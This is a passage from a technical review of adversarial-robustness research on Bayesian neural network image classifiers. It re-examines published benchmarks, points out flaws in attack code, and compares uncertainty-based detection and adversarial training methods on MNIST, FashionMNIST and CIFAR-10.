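They also tried an attack called ZOO, which estimates the gradient by querying the network with slightly different inputs, and found it much less effective against Bayesian networks. This makes it less likely that a coding error in the gradients explains all the results, but doesn't rule it out. A network with extremely confident outputs may return the same rounded probabilities for both inputs, which makes the estimated gradient zero. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only for infinitely wide networks and only against gradient-based attacks.

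#### An attack with oversized steps

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed adding a penalty during training to make Bayesian networks more robust. Feng and colleagues found that Zhang's code calculated each gradient from one randomly chosen network instead of the averaged prediction. The code also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, though the perturbation limit was below 1, so each step pushed every pixel to one end of its allowed range and the attack could never settle on a value in between. A normal step is smaller than the limit, and Feng and colleagues used a tenth of the limit.

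At a limit of 0.16, where Zhang and colleagues claimed the largest benefit, accuracy under PGD was 11.38% with the original code and 4.22% with the corrected code. At 0.3, the corrections reduced accuracy from 3.64% to 0.04%. The limit was the same within each comparison, so the corrections alone account for the differences. The network was hardly robust even under the faulty attack.

### Checks for later evaluations

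Feng and colleagues turned these failures into seven recommendations for testing a Bayesian classifier:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the model. If the classifier is random and the loss is convex, attack the loss of the averaged prediction.
2. Make sure the code applies the softmax only once. All the papers they re-examined had this fault.
3. Fix the normalisation layers at test time, but leave dropout and other random components on.
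4. Monitor the gradients throughout the attack. They should never vanish while the attacker is trying to change the label.
5. Increase the perturbation limit to see whether the model breaks. If it does, look for gradients that are too small or too uninformative to guide an attack at the normal limit. If it doesn't, attack a deterministic network with parameters from the posterior, or several fixed samples.
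6. If PGD fails, try a stronger standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack.
7. Design the attack for the whole system. For a detector, this means targeting the uncertainty as well as the label.

The fifth check works because a large enough limit lets an attacker erase the image. If the classifier still seems accurate at that point, the attack must be broken. An even simpler test is to compare the attack with random changes of the same size, and Carbone and colleagues had already published the numbers for it.

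None of the seven checks covers the images that a detector should accept, even though the clipped noisy images made epistemic uncertainty look better than it was. Looking at a few of those images after processing would have revealed the problem. Reporting separate AUROCs against clean and noisy images would also have revealed it, because a detector that seems to work only against the noisy ones has not learned to recognise attacks.

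## One benchmark for four kinds of Bayesian inference

After correcting other researchers' attacks, Feng and colleagues trained their own Bayesian networks with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference (PSVI) and FSVI, and attacked them all the same way. If uncertainty about the weights reveals adversarial examples, methods that approximate the posterior better should detect more of them.

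The benchmark used a small four-layer convolutional network (CNN) on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and ResNet-18, a deeper standard classifier, on CIFAR-10. It left out HMC on CIFAR-10 because HMC would have needed too much computation. The attacker knew the whole model and could change each pixel by at most the usual limits of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Each attack step averaged the predictions of 10 posterior samples, and the final prediction averaged 100. PGD took 40 steps, and PGD+ took 40 more to lower total uncertainty. The detector rejected inputs based only on their total uncertainty.

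Half the images in each test set were clean and half were attacked. For comparison, Feng and colleagues also replaced the attacked half with images with added Gaussian noise, using a standard deviation equal to the attack's limit. This noise moves an image about as far, in Euclidean distance, as the largest allowed attack, so the difference between the two results comes mostly from the attacker's choice of direction.

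The table gives average selective accuracy (ASA). When an attack fools the classifier completely, random rejection scores 50%, and the highest and lowest possible scores are 84.4% and 15.6%.

| Dataset | Inference | Noise | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 99.95% | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 99.97% | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | PSVI | 99.98% | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
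| MNIST | FSVI | 98.8% | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 98.8% | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 99.1% | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST | PSVI | 98.9% | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 97.9% | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 99.4% | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | PSVI | 99.4% | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 99.0% | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

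Noise barely lowered the scores. On CIFAR-10, scores stayed at 77–85% under FGSM but fell to 20–23% under PGD and about 20% under PGD+.

### Why PGD defeats the detector and FGSM does not

PGD targets only the label, yet the selective accuracy curve falls under PGD for most of these networks. FGSM does less damage, and not just because it changes fewer labels. Both attacks made the PSVI network misclassify almost every MNIST image, with accuracy falling to 2.6% under FGSM and 0.6% under PGD, but its ASA was 75% under FGSM and 35% under PGD.

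The two attacks differ in how confident they leave the network, because FGSM may stop near a class boundary while PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. Feng and colleagues found that total uncertainty after FGSM did not fall below its level on clean images, so the detector still rejected many attacked images first. The PSVI network's loss on accepted images, averaged over all rejection rates, was 2.5 under FGSM and 8.8 under PGD.

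With ten classes, a prediction can have both high loss and high uncertainty. A network that spread its probability evenly over the nine wrong digits would have a very high loss and an entropy of 3.2 bits, close to the maximum of 3.3, so the detector would reject the image. The falling curves show that PGD usually concentrated the probability on one wrong class instead, an experimental result that the loss function does not guarantee.

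The FGSM scores need to be read against the accuracy before any rejection, because FGSM left many labels correct. One can calculate the starting accuracy, and the score of a perfect ranking, from the published accuracies. On CIFAR-10 this gives:

| Inference | Random ranking | Measured ASA | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 60.3% | 77.0% | about 91% |
| PSVI | 66.0% | 82.4% | about 93% |
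| FSVI | 68.7% | 85.2% | about 94% |

All three networks scored between 16 and 17 points above random. FSVI's eight-point lead over dropout therefore comes from labels that FGSM failed to change, and is little evidence of better detection.

### How close the methods come to complete failure

Feng and colleagues conclude that all the methods fail, with scores quite close to their stated minimum of 12.5%. This describes CIFAR-10 well, but across the whole table, only 11 of the 22 scores under PGD and PGD+ are within ten points of the exact minimum of 15.6%, and HMC's scores are far above it.

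The dropout, PSVI and FSVI networks all did far worse than random rejection. The lower of the PGD and PGD+ scores for each of these networks ranged from 17.5% to 28.9%, whereas random rejection would give about 50%.

PGD+ was sometimes no stronger than PGD. The dropout network on MNIST scored 24.6% under PGD and 27.3% under PGD+, and PSVI on CIFAR-10 scored almost the same under both. The reported errors for the dropout scores are 1.2 and 1.8 points, so chance may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that rounding errors determine much of the movement once PGD has made a network almost certain. The gradient of the entropy is then tiny, but each further step still moves every pixel by the full step size in the direction of the gradient's sign. A stricter evaluation would run both attacks on each image and keep the more damaging result, which would probably lower the scores further.

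### The HMC exception

On MNIST, HMC had an ASA of 63.2% under PGD and 60.2% under PGD+. Both averages are above the starting accuracy of about 50%, so the curve must have risen somewhere and the detector did better than chance. On FashionMNIST, its ASA was 47.7% under PGD, slightly worse than chance, and 41.3% under PGD+, clearly worse.

HMC's only advantage is in its uncertainty estimates. Under PGD, it labelled 0.6% of attacked MNIST digits correctly, about the same as the other Bayesian networks, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network. But HMC was much less confident in its wrong predictions. Under PGD+, the average loss on accepted MNIST images was 4.5 for HMC and between 10.0 and 10.8 for the other three methods.

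Even taken at face value, 63% is a modest result, less than 40% of the way from random to perfect rejection. It is also an average over every rejection rate, so we can't infer from it how many attacks HMC would catch at a threshold that rejects 1% of clean images.

#### Better inference

The explanation most favourable to the Bayesian approach is that HMC represents the posterior more faithfully, so its sampled networks still disagree where an approximation would give false certainty. HMC had the highest score of the four methods in every test with PGD or PGD+. An earlier paper, *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods* (Vadera, Shukla and colleagues, 2020), also reported excellent robustness under FGSM and PGD for networks sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which includes HMC. However, that claim concerns the robustness of predictions, and HMC's predictions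 were not more robust in the benchmark.

If better inference were the reason, the approximations should follow the same order, with FSVI ahead of PSVI and dropout. They did under PGD on MNIST, but under PGD+ the order reversed on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, with dropout first and FSVI last. Feng and colleagues write that FSVI resisted strong attacks better than PSVI and dropout on ResNet-18, but their CIFAR-10 scores do not support this. FSVI came second under PGD, and its 0.2-point lead under PGD+ is smaller than the reported errors.

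More accurate inference can also make a network less robust. When Izmailov and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and other distortions, their carefully run HMC networks were less accurate than ensembles and, under severe corruption, less accurate than a single ordinary network. These corruptions were not adversarial, but the result weakens any general assumption that a better posterior gives more protection.

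#### The network and its training data

HMC's training may also have differed from that of the other methods. In their appendix, Feng and colleagues say that they trained the HMC network on 10,000 MNIST images to save memory, out of the usual 60,000. Less data leaves a wider posterior, and hence more disagreement among the sampled networks, whatever the quality of the inference. HMC was indeed unusually hesitant on clean digits. Its average loss on the ones it accepted was 0.20, which corresponds to a probability of about 82% for the right label, while the other methods had losses of 0.02 or less. (The loss was only 0.10 when half of the digits were noisy, which is odd, so the exact figure may not be reliable.)

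The benchmark does not compare dropout, PSVI and FSVI when all three are trained on the same 10,000 images, a comparison that would separate the effect of the data from that of the inference method.

It is also unclear whether the appendix describes the network in the results:

- The appendix gives HMC's test accuracy as around 96%, but the main results list 99.26% on MNIST. The lower figure does match the HMC network from the code audit, which had a clean accuracy of 95.89%.
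- The description of HMC's training covers only MNIST, but the results include FashionMNIST.
- Feng and colleagues say that the HMC network had only 100,000 parameters. The layers they list for the CNN add up to between about 430,000 and 825,000, depending on how the convolutions treat the edge of the image.

The appendix also describes a very short HMC run. For each sample, HMC simulates the path of a particle in many small steps, and a longer path makes successive samples less alike. Izmailov and colleagues recommend a path length of $\pi/2$ times the standard deviation of the prior. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.70, or 70,248 steps per sample. Feng and colleagues report 20 steps of size 0.001, a path length of 0.02. That would meet the recommendation only if the prior had a standard deviation of about 0.013, and they do not give the prior they used. The run's 200 paths, including the 100 whose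 samples they discarded, have a total length of 4, which is less than six of Izmailov and colleagues' paths.

If the settings in the appendix are correct, the HMC runs were short and their samples probably cover only part of the posterior. HMC is regarded as the reference method only when it runs long enough to converge. This equally weakens the claims that exact inference fails on FashionMNIST and that it helps on MNIST.

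#### An attack that is not yet strong enough

A stronger attack might lower HMC's score to the level of the other methods. PGD+ lowered HMC's score on MNIST by only 3 points compared with PGD, whereas it lowered PSVI's by 15 and FSVI's by 21. Either HMC's uncertainty is harder to reduce, or the second stage of the attack works badly against HMC.

The number of posterior samples could matter here. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) studies classifiers that draw new samples for each prediction. The attacker calculates a perturbation on one set of sampled networks, but a different set then classifies the image. The best attack direction differs slightly between the two sets, and the angle between the two directions tends to grow with the variation in the networks' gradients. Using more samples in the attack reduces the angle.

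Their experiments on FashionMNIST fit this account. Under one-step attacks calculated from 100 samples, one network kept 48% accuracy and another kept 36.5%. The first network's predictions varied about 2.5 times as much from sample to sample as the second's. If HMC's networks vary more than PSVI's, 10 samples per step may be enough to attack PSVI but too few to attack HMC. But PGD can draw new samples at each step, so 40 steps use up to 400 draws. Däubener and Fischer note that iterative attacks may need only a few samples per step for this reason.

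Feng and colleagues found no need for more than 10 samples because the attacks already succeeded. Against HMC, though, an attacker could probably remove the mismatch. According to the appendix, the HMC run kept 100 sampled networks, and the classifier averages 100 samples. If those samples are the same 100 networks, prediction adds no randomness, and the attacker can use all of them at every step for ten times the computation.

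The gradients may also be poor guides for an attack. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020) attacked HMC networks with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with random perturbations inside the limit, keeps those that raise the loss most, combines and mutates them, and repeats. It was up to 40% more effective than PGD on MNIST and up to 30% more effective on FashionMNIST. They also trained an ordinary network to imitate the Bayesian network's predictions and attacked the imitation. This also worked considerably better than PGD on MNIST.

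The comparison favoured the new attacks, because PGD had only five steps and appears to have averaged the sampled networks' gradients instead of using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The perturbation limits were also small, at 0.1 and 0.05. Yuan and colleagues measured only accuracy, and the 40-step PGD in the benchmark had already reduced HMC's accuracy on MNIST to almost zero. It remains open whether a gradient-free search, or an attack on a substitute model, would lower HMC's *uncertainty* further than PGD+ did. Feng and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, which they considered sufficient.

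These explanations are compatible, and the benchmark can't distinguish between them. The HMC result on MNIST is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it is weak support for using HMC as a defence.

### Making foreign images look familiar

Bayesian uncertainty is more established as a way to detect semantic shift, where an input belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on. Feng and colleagues attacked this use too. They mixed each network's usual test images with an equal number of foreign ones and altered only the foreign images. These were pictures of clothing for the MNIST networks, digits for the FashionMNIST networks, and photographed house numbers (SVHN) for the CIFAR-10 networks. Any label the network gives a foreign image is wrong, so the attacker doesn't need to change the label, only to lower total uncertainty.

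| Usual images | Inference | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 83.9% | 61.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.9% | 55.2% | 20.0% |
| MNIST | PSVI | 83.9% | 48.2% | 18.0% |
| MNIST | FSVI | 84.1% | 60.0% | 15.5% |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 77.6% | 61.9% | 45.1% |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 77.1% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| FashionMNIST | PSVI | 75.3% | 46.5% | 16.8% |
| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 76.8% | 28.9% | 15.2% |
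| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.5% | 75.3% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | PSVI | 79.2% | 73.0% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 80.5% | 78.2% | 15.2% |

Without an attack, the MNIST networks separated digits from clothing almost perfectly. After PGD, all the networks except the HMC ones rejected nearly all of their usual images before the foreign ones. With such an MNIST network, rejecting half the images would have discarded almost every digit and kept almost every picture of clothing, each labelled as a digit. All nine scores are lower than the same networks' scores under PGD+, probably because the attacker can push a foreign image towards whichever class is easiest to reach.

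HMC again resisted the attack better. Feng and colleagues describe its scores of 47.2% and 45.1% as worse than random rejection because they are below 50%. But the classifiers also make mistakes on their usual images, so random rejection would score 49.6% on the MNIST mix and 46.2% on the FashionMNIST mix. Given the reported errors of 2.1 and 1.5 points, HMC was roughly at chance in both tests, so the attack made its uncertainty useless for choosing which images to reject but did not clearly reverse the ranking.

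Feng and colleagues also say that FGSM was too weak to turn the curve downwards. This is true on CIFAR-10 but doesn't fit FSVI's result on FashionMNIST, where its score of 28.9% is far below its starting accuracy of 46.3%. A single step that targets uncertainty directly can therefore be enough to turn the curve downwards.

*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) reports the same reversal. Before any attack, entropy separated CIFAR-10 images from out-of-distribution ones with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC dropped to 0.14 after an attack on only the out-of-distribution images, to 0.47 after an attack on only the CIFAR-10 images, and to 0.03 after an attack on both. Lowering uncertainty on the out-of-distribution images thus reduced the AUROC more than raising uncertainty on the CIFAR-10 images did.

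*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* reports the opposite for its small MNIST network, where raising entropy was easier. The size of the allowed change may explain part of the disagreement with Feng and colleagues. The MNIST attack in *Evasion Attacks* could move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. A limit of 0.3 on each of 784 pixels permits a distance of up to 8.4, which leaves much more room to alter an unfamiliar image until the network confidently assigns it to a familiar class.

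### Epistemic uncertainty, smaller limits and larger networks

Feng and colleagues did not compare total with epistemic uncertainty in the benchmark, because the epistemic score had shown no advantage in the corrected cats-and-dogs test. The comparison would have been most interesting for HMC. Its resistance on MNIST might come from disagreement among the sampled networks or from individual networks that are each unsure, and total uncertainty does not distinguish between the two.

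The closest evidence comes from Schweighofer and colleagues, who measured how well many uncertainty scores from ensembles separated attacked images from the originals. They were surprised that epistemic measures did worse than total and aleatoric ones, even though their attacks targeted a single network, which should have favoured the epistemic measures. They also tried treating unusually *low* uncertainty as the sign of a PGD attack. This approach fits the falling curves in the benchmark, but they warn that an attacker could defeat it by keeping aleatoric uncertainty close to its original value.

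Detection at smaller perturbation limits is also untested. Feng and colleagues varied the limit only when measuring accuracy, and found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks over ordinary ones. At small limits, accuracy depended heavily on the random seed and training settings, so a single comparison could easily mislead. They suggest varying the limit for detection as future work. A small limit might make detection easier, because an image that can only just cross into the wrong class may have to stay where the network is uncertain.

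The benchmark also doesn't test HMC on a large network. Rerunning HMC at that scale would take a very large amount of computation. Izmailov and colleagues estimate that their CIFAR-10 run took as much as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. But they also promised to release their samples, which include 720 sets of weights for a 20-layer ResNet. Attacking those networks would test both total and epistemic uncertainty on a much better approximation to the posterior than the benchmark's, without a new HMC run.

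## Models trained to resist attack or to reject attacked inputs

The Bayesian networks in the benchmark learned only from clean images. Adversarial training, the standard way to make an ordinary network more robust, attacks the network throughout training and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\hat{y}(x+\eta; w),\, y)\right].$$

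According to Feng and colleagues, no other method's robustness at the usual perturbation limits has held up under later attacks. But this formula rewards the network for labeling attacked images correctly and confidently, whereas a detector needs the network to be less certain about attacked images than about clean ones. Some researchers therefore train networks directly to be uncertain about attacked images.

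### Bayesian networks trained on attacked images

In 2018, Liu and colleagues proposed Adv-BNN, which replaces the training images of a Bayesian network with adversarial examples made during training. They expected the network's random weights to add to the protection. A year later, Zimmermann found that the robustness fell significantly when the attack averaged gradients over the sampled networks. Feng and colleagues, who review this work, add that adversarial training alone may explain the remaining robustness.

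Doan and colleagues observed in 2022 that this kind of training can make the posterior collapse onto one group of similar networks, and they proposed a training objective based on information gain instead. A collapse would be especially harmful to an epistemic detector, because it measures disagreement between networks, and nearly identical networks have almost none. These early studies tested only accuracy, so they don't show how the training affected the uncertainty scores.

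Feng and colleagues also object that such methods are no longer Bayesian inference in the usual sense. Variational training works because of an identity:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)] \;=\; \mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})] - \log p(\mathcal{D}).$$

The left side is the training loss. The last term is the same for every $q$, so lowering the loss brings $q$ closer to the posterior. If attacked images replace the data $\mathcal{D}$ and change as the network changes, lowering the loss no longer brings $q$ closer to the original posterior.

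A detector can use any score that ranks attacked images above clean ones, even if the score doesn't come from a true posterior. But the theoretical reason to expect high uncertainty away from the training data applies to the true posterior, so for a network trained on attacks, the evidence that detection works has to come from experiments.

### A posterior that includes the attacker

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, make the attack part of the probability model. They assume that each training label depends on an unobserved, attacked version $x'$ of the training image. A distribution $p(x' \mid x, w)$, the "adversarial channel", describes what the attacker might do. The posterior becomes

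$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(w) \prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_i, w)}\left[p(y_i \mid x', w)\right].$$

They call this the robust posterior. It is a valid posterior, but for a different model from the one that assumes clean inputs. The method reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the channel always returns the worst attack, the prior is flat, and one keeps only the most probable weights.

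In practice, Arce and colleagues replace the logarithm of an average, which is hard to optimise, with the average of the logarithms, which is a lower bound. If the network gives the right label 99% probability under one possible attack and 1% under another, the logarithm of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logarithms is −2.31. The substitute therefore penalises a single failure more heavily, and maximising it generally leads to a different distribution from the robust posterior. Both versions reward high probability for the right label on attacked images, rather than greater uncertainty.

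The MNIST tests used a small convolutional network with mean-field inference. The table gives results for image changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2. The "mixed attacks" network was trained on random noise and one-step attacks with three goals. A second network generated the attacks used to train the "learned attacker" network. Purification keeps training unchanged and averages the predictions for stored training images, weighting each prediction by how likely its image is to be the original of the incoming one.

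| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD | Entropy attack | PGD+ | Average loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 89% | 53% | 16.3 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 79% | 60% | 14.9 |
| Mixed attacks | 97% | 70% | 94% | 87% | 2.9 |
| Learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 93% | 83% | 4.6 |
| Purification | 89% | 81% | 88% | 84% | 4.1 |

Training on mixed attacks greatly improved accuracy under PGD. The advantage over ordinary adversarial training is less certain, because that baseline seems to have trained badly, with a clean accuracy of only 87%. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) reports 99.5% for adversarial training on the same dataset, with a larger network and stronger training attacks. Purification took about 2.5 seconds per image, over 1,000 times as long as a normal prediction.

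The PGD+ results look odd, since the undefended network was far more accurate under PGD+ than under PGD. This is probably because the second stage of this version raises entropy, whereas the second stage of the original PGD+ lowers it. Raising entropy after the label has changed pushes an image back towards the class boundary, and some images cross it again. The higher entropy also makes the image easier for a detector to reject, so these results don't show how a detector would do against an attacker trying to evade it.

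Arce and colleagues ran one test of rejection. They mixed equal numbers of MNIST digits and FashionMNIST pictures, rejected the half with the highest total uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. They attacked the digits with their PGD+ and altered the clothing pictures to lower the entropy of the network's predictions. The networks trained on mixed attacks and on a learned attacker did best at every attack strength. But a network scores well on this test by accepting attacked digits and labelling them correctly. A network that rejected every attacked digit would score zero, because only clothing would remain. The test therefore measures how well a network labels attacked digits and rejects foreign images at a single rejection rate, not how well it detects adversarial examples.

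Under PGD, the mixed-attacks network still mislabelled 30% of images and had an average loss of 2.9. With ten classes, a correct prediction gives the right label a probability of at least 10%, and so has a loss of at most 2.3. The mistakes must then have an average loss of at least 4.2, which corresponds to a probability of 1.5% for the right label. The loss doesn't show whether the network put most of the remaining probability on one wrong label or spread it over several.

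### Training the uncertainty itself

Malinin and Gales trained Prior Networks to label attacked images correctly but with high uncertainty. A Prior Network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class. The prediction for class $c$ is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum of these numbers, and a larger sum means less epistemic uncertainty. For a clean image, the training target is 101 for the right class and 1 for every other class. For an attacked image, it is 2 and 1. With ten classes, these targets imply the following values:

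| Training target | Probability of right class | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 92% | 0.67 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Attacked image | 18% | 3.28 bits | 0.49 bits |

The adaptive attack takes the network's prediction for the clean image, swaps the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and searches for an altered image that produces the swapped prediction. If the match is exact, the predicted label changes but total uncertainty does not.

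On CIFAR-10, the joint success rate (for attacks that both change the label and evade the detector) reached its maximum of 50% for an undefended network, for one with ordinary adversarial training, and for the dropout versions of both. For the Prior Network it was 25% after 1,000 steps. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller. Training for the right label thus left the uncertainty score unprotected, while training for uncertainty gave some protection. (An earlier Prior Network from Malinin and Gales kept joint success to a peak of 15%, but against attackers who ignored the detector.)

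Even 25% is a weak result, because the detector then also rejects 25% of clean images. The attack may not be the strongest possible, since it fixes only the averaged prediction, while the detector uses mutual information. An attack on the whole distribution was harder to optimise and less successful.

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, applied a similar idea to ensembles of five dropout networks. They attack the epistemic uncertainty $U$ with one gradient step of size $\epsilon$, chosen at random up to 0.02, and add a penalty to the training loss:

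$$5\left(\frac{U(x') - U(x)}{\log K} - \frac{\epsilon}{0.02}\right)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The penalty is zero if uncertainty rises in proportion to the size of the change, by as much as the maximum possible entropy at 0.02.

The test of foreign-image detection used the area under the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below 1%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5.

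| Usual and foreign images | Attack on uncertainty | Ordinary training | Training on label attacks | Training on uncertainty attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and FashionMNIST | No | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| MNIST and FashionMNIST | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | No | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Yes | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Training on label attacks again failed to protect the uncertainty score. Training on uncertainty attacks seems to have worked, but the last row is suspicious because an attack meant to hide foreign images made them easier to detect, raising the score from 0.68 to 0.84.

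The network may have learned to make the gradient misleading near each image, in which case an attack with many steps could still lower the uncertainty. Everett and colleagues left such attacks to future work and did not test adversarial examples that change a label.

### Confidence that falls with distance

Stutz and colleagues trained an ordinary network to lose confidence as an attack gets larger. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), is a useful comparison because its score is the highest output probability of a single network, with no sampled weights. For an image changed by $\eta$, the target probabilities are

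$$\lambda \cdot \text{(all on the right class)} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{(equal for all classes)}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \frac{\|\eta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)^{10}.$$

With ten classes and the MNIST limit of 0.3, a change of 0.03 lowers the target probability of the right class to 41%, and a change of 0.06 lowers it to 20%. At the limit, the target gives all classes equal probability. The training is meant to keep the network uncertain beyond the limit, so that it also rejects kinds of attack it has never seen.

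They set the rejection threshold to accept 99% of the clean images that the network labelled correctly. They then ran seven kinds of attack, most of which maximised confidence in a wrong label, and kept the most damaging result for each image. The table gives the error rate on accepted images for three networks, all of which could reject inputs.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CCAT |
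|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, limit 0.3 (used in training) | 100% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| MNIST, limit 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 0.03 (used in training) | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT handled some unfamiliar attacks much better than adversarial training did, but it was slightly worse against the attacks used in training. On CIFAR-10 it still failed on more than half of the accepted images in every row.

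The measured error rates also depended on the number of attack runs. On SVHN, the most successful single run gave CCAT an error rate of 23.6%, but combining all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the rate rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. A test with one run would therefore have greatly exaggerated CCAT's advantage.

### The cost of rejecting harmless changes

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found that CCAT often rejects images that have barely changed, a problem these error rates don't measure. Robust accuracy with detection counts the rejection of any altered image as a success, however small the change. On MNIST with a limit of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%. Yet for 99.30% of test images, it rejected some version in which no pixel had changed by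 more than 0.02.

The training objective comes close to requiring this behaviour. At a change of 0.02, CCAT's target confidence is 55%, and Stutz and colleagues report a threshold of about 60% for SVHN. If the MNIST threshold was similar, a network that learned its target perfectly would reject these images. Everett and colleagues' penalty carries the same risk, since it trains the network towards a very large rise in epistemic uncertainty at 0.02.

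Rejecting such images is a drawback because a more robust network could have labelled them correctly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to take over. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service could cause this with changes nobody would notice. The 99.30% figure comes from a deliberate search for changes that cause rejection, so it doesn't mean that random noise of the same size would usually have that effect.

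Chen and colleagues count an image as a failure if the system accepts and misclassifies any allowed altered version of it, or if the system rejects any version altered by up to a chosen size. The table shows the failure rate on MNIST at the larger limit of 0.4.

| Method | Only clean rejections count | Rejections up to 0.02 count | Rejections up to 0.04 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | 24.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
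| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training with a consistency check | 9.6% | 9.7% | 9.8% |

Their own method, the consistency check, runs PGD within a small radius of the incoming image and rejects the image if the label changes. This is a practical version of Tramèr's method for building a detector from a robust classifier, and it uses no uncertainty score. It still performs poorly on harder images, with a 44% failure rate on SVHN even for the kind of attack used in training.

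### A test for adversarially trained Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues called for Bayesian defences that protect uncertainty as well as accuracy. The 2025 framework is a step towards this, but its experiments don't compare total with epistemic uncertainty, or include a full selective accuracy curve for a mix of clean and attacked images under an attack that lowers uncertainty. One could run both tests on the existing networks with the original PGD+. Comparing these networks with an ordinary network trained on the same attacks would show whether sampling the weights adds anything. Testing them on slightly altered images that they still label correctly would show how many harmless changes they reject.

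As with the FGSM scores, one would have to compare any ASA with the starting accuracy. The mixed-attacks network labelled 97% of clean images and 70% of PGD images correctly, so on an equal mix of the two, random rejection would give an ASA of about 83.5% and perfect ranking about 98.6%. An ASA of 84% would therefore mean almost no detection for this network, although it would be nearly perfect for an undefended network that mislabels every attacked image.
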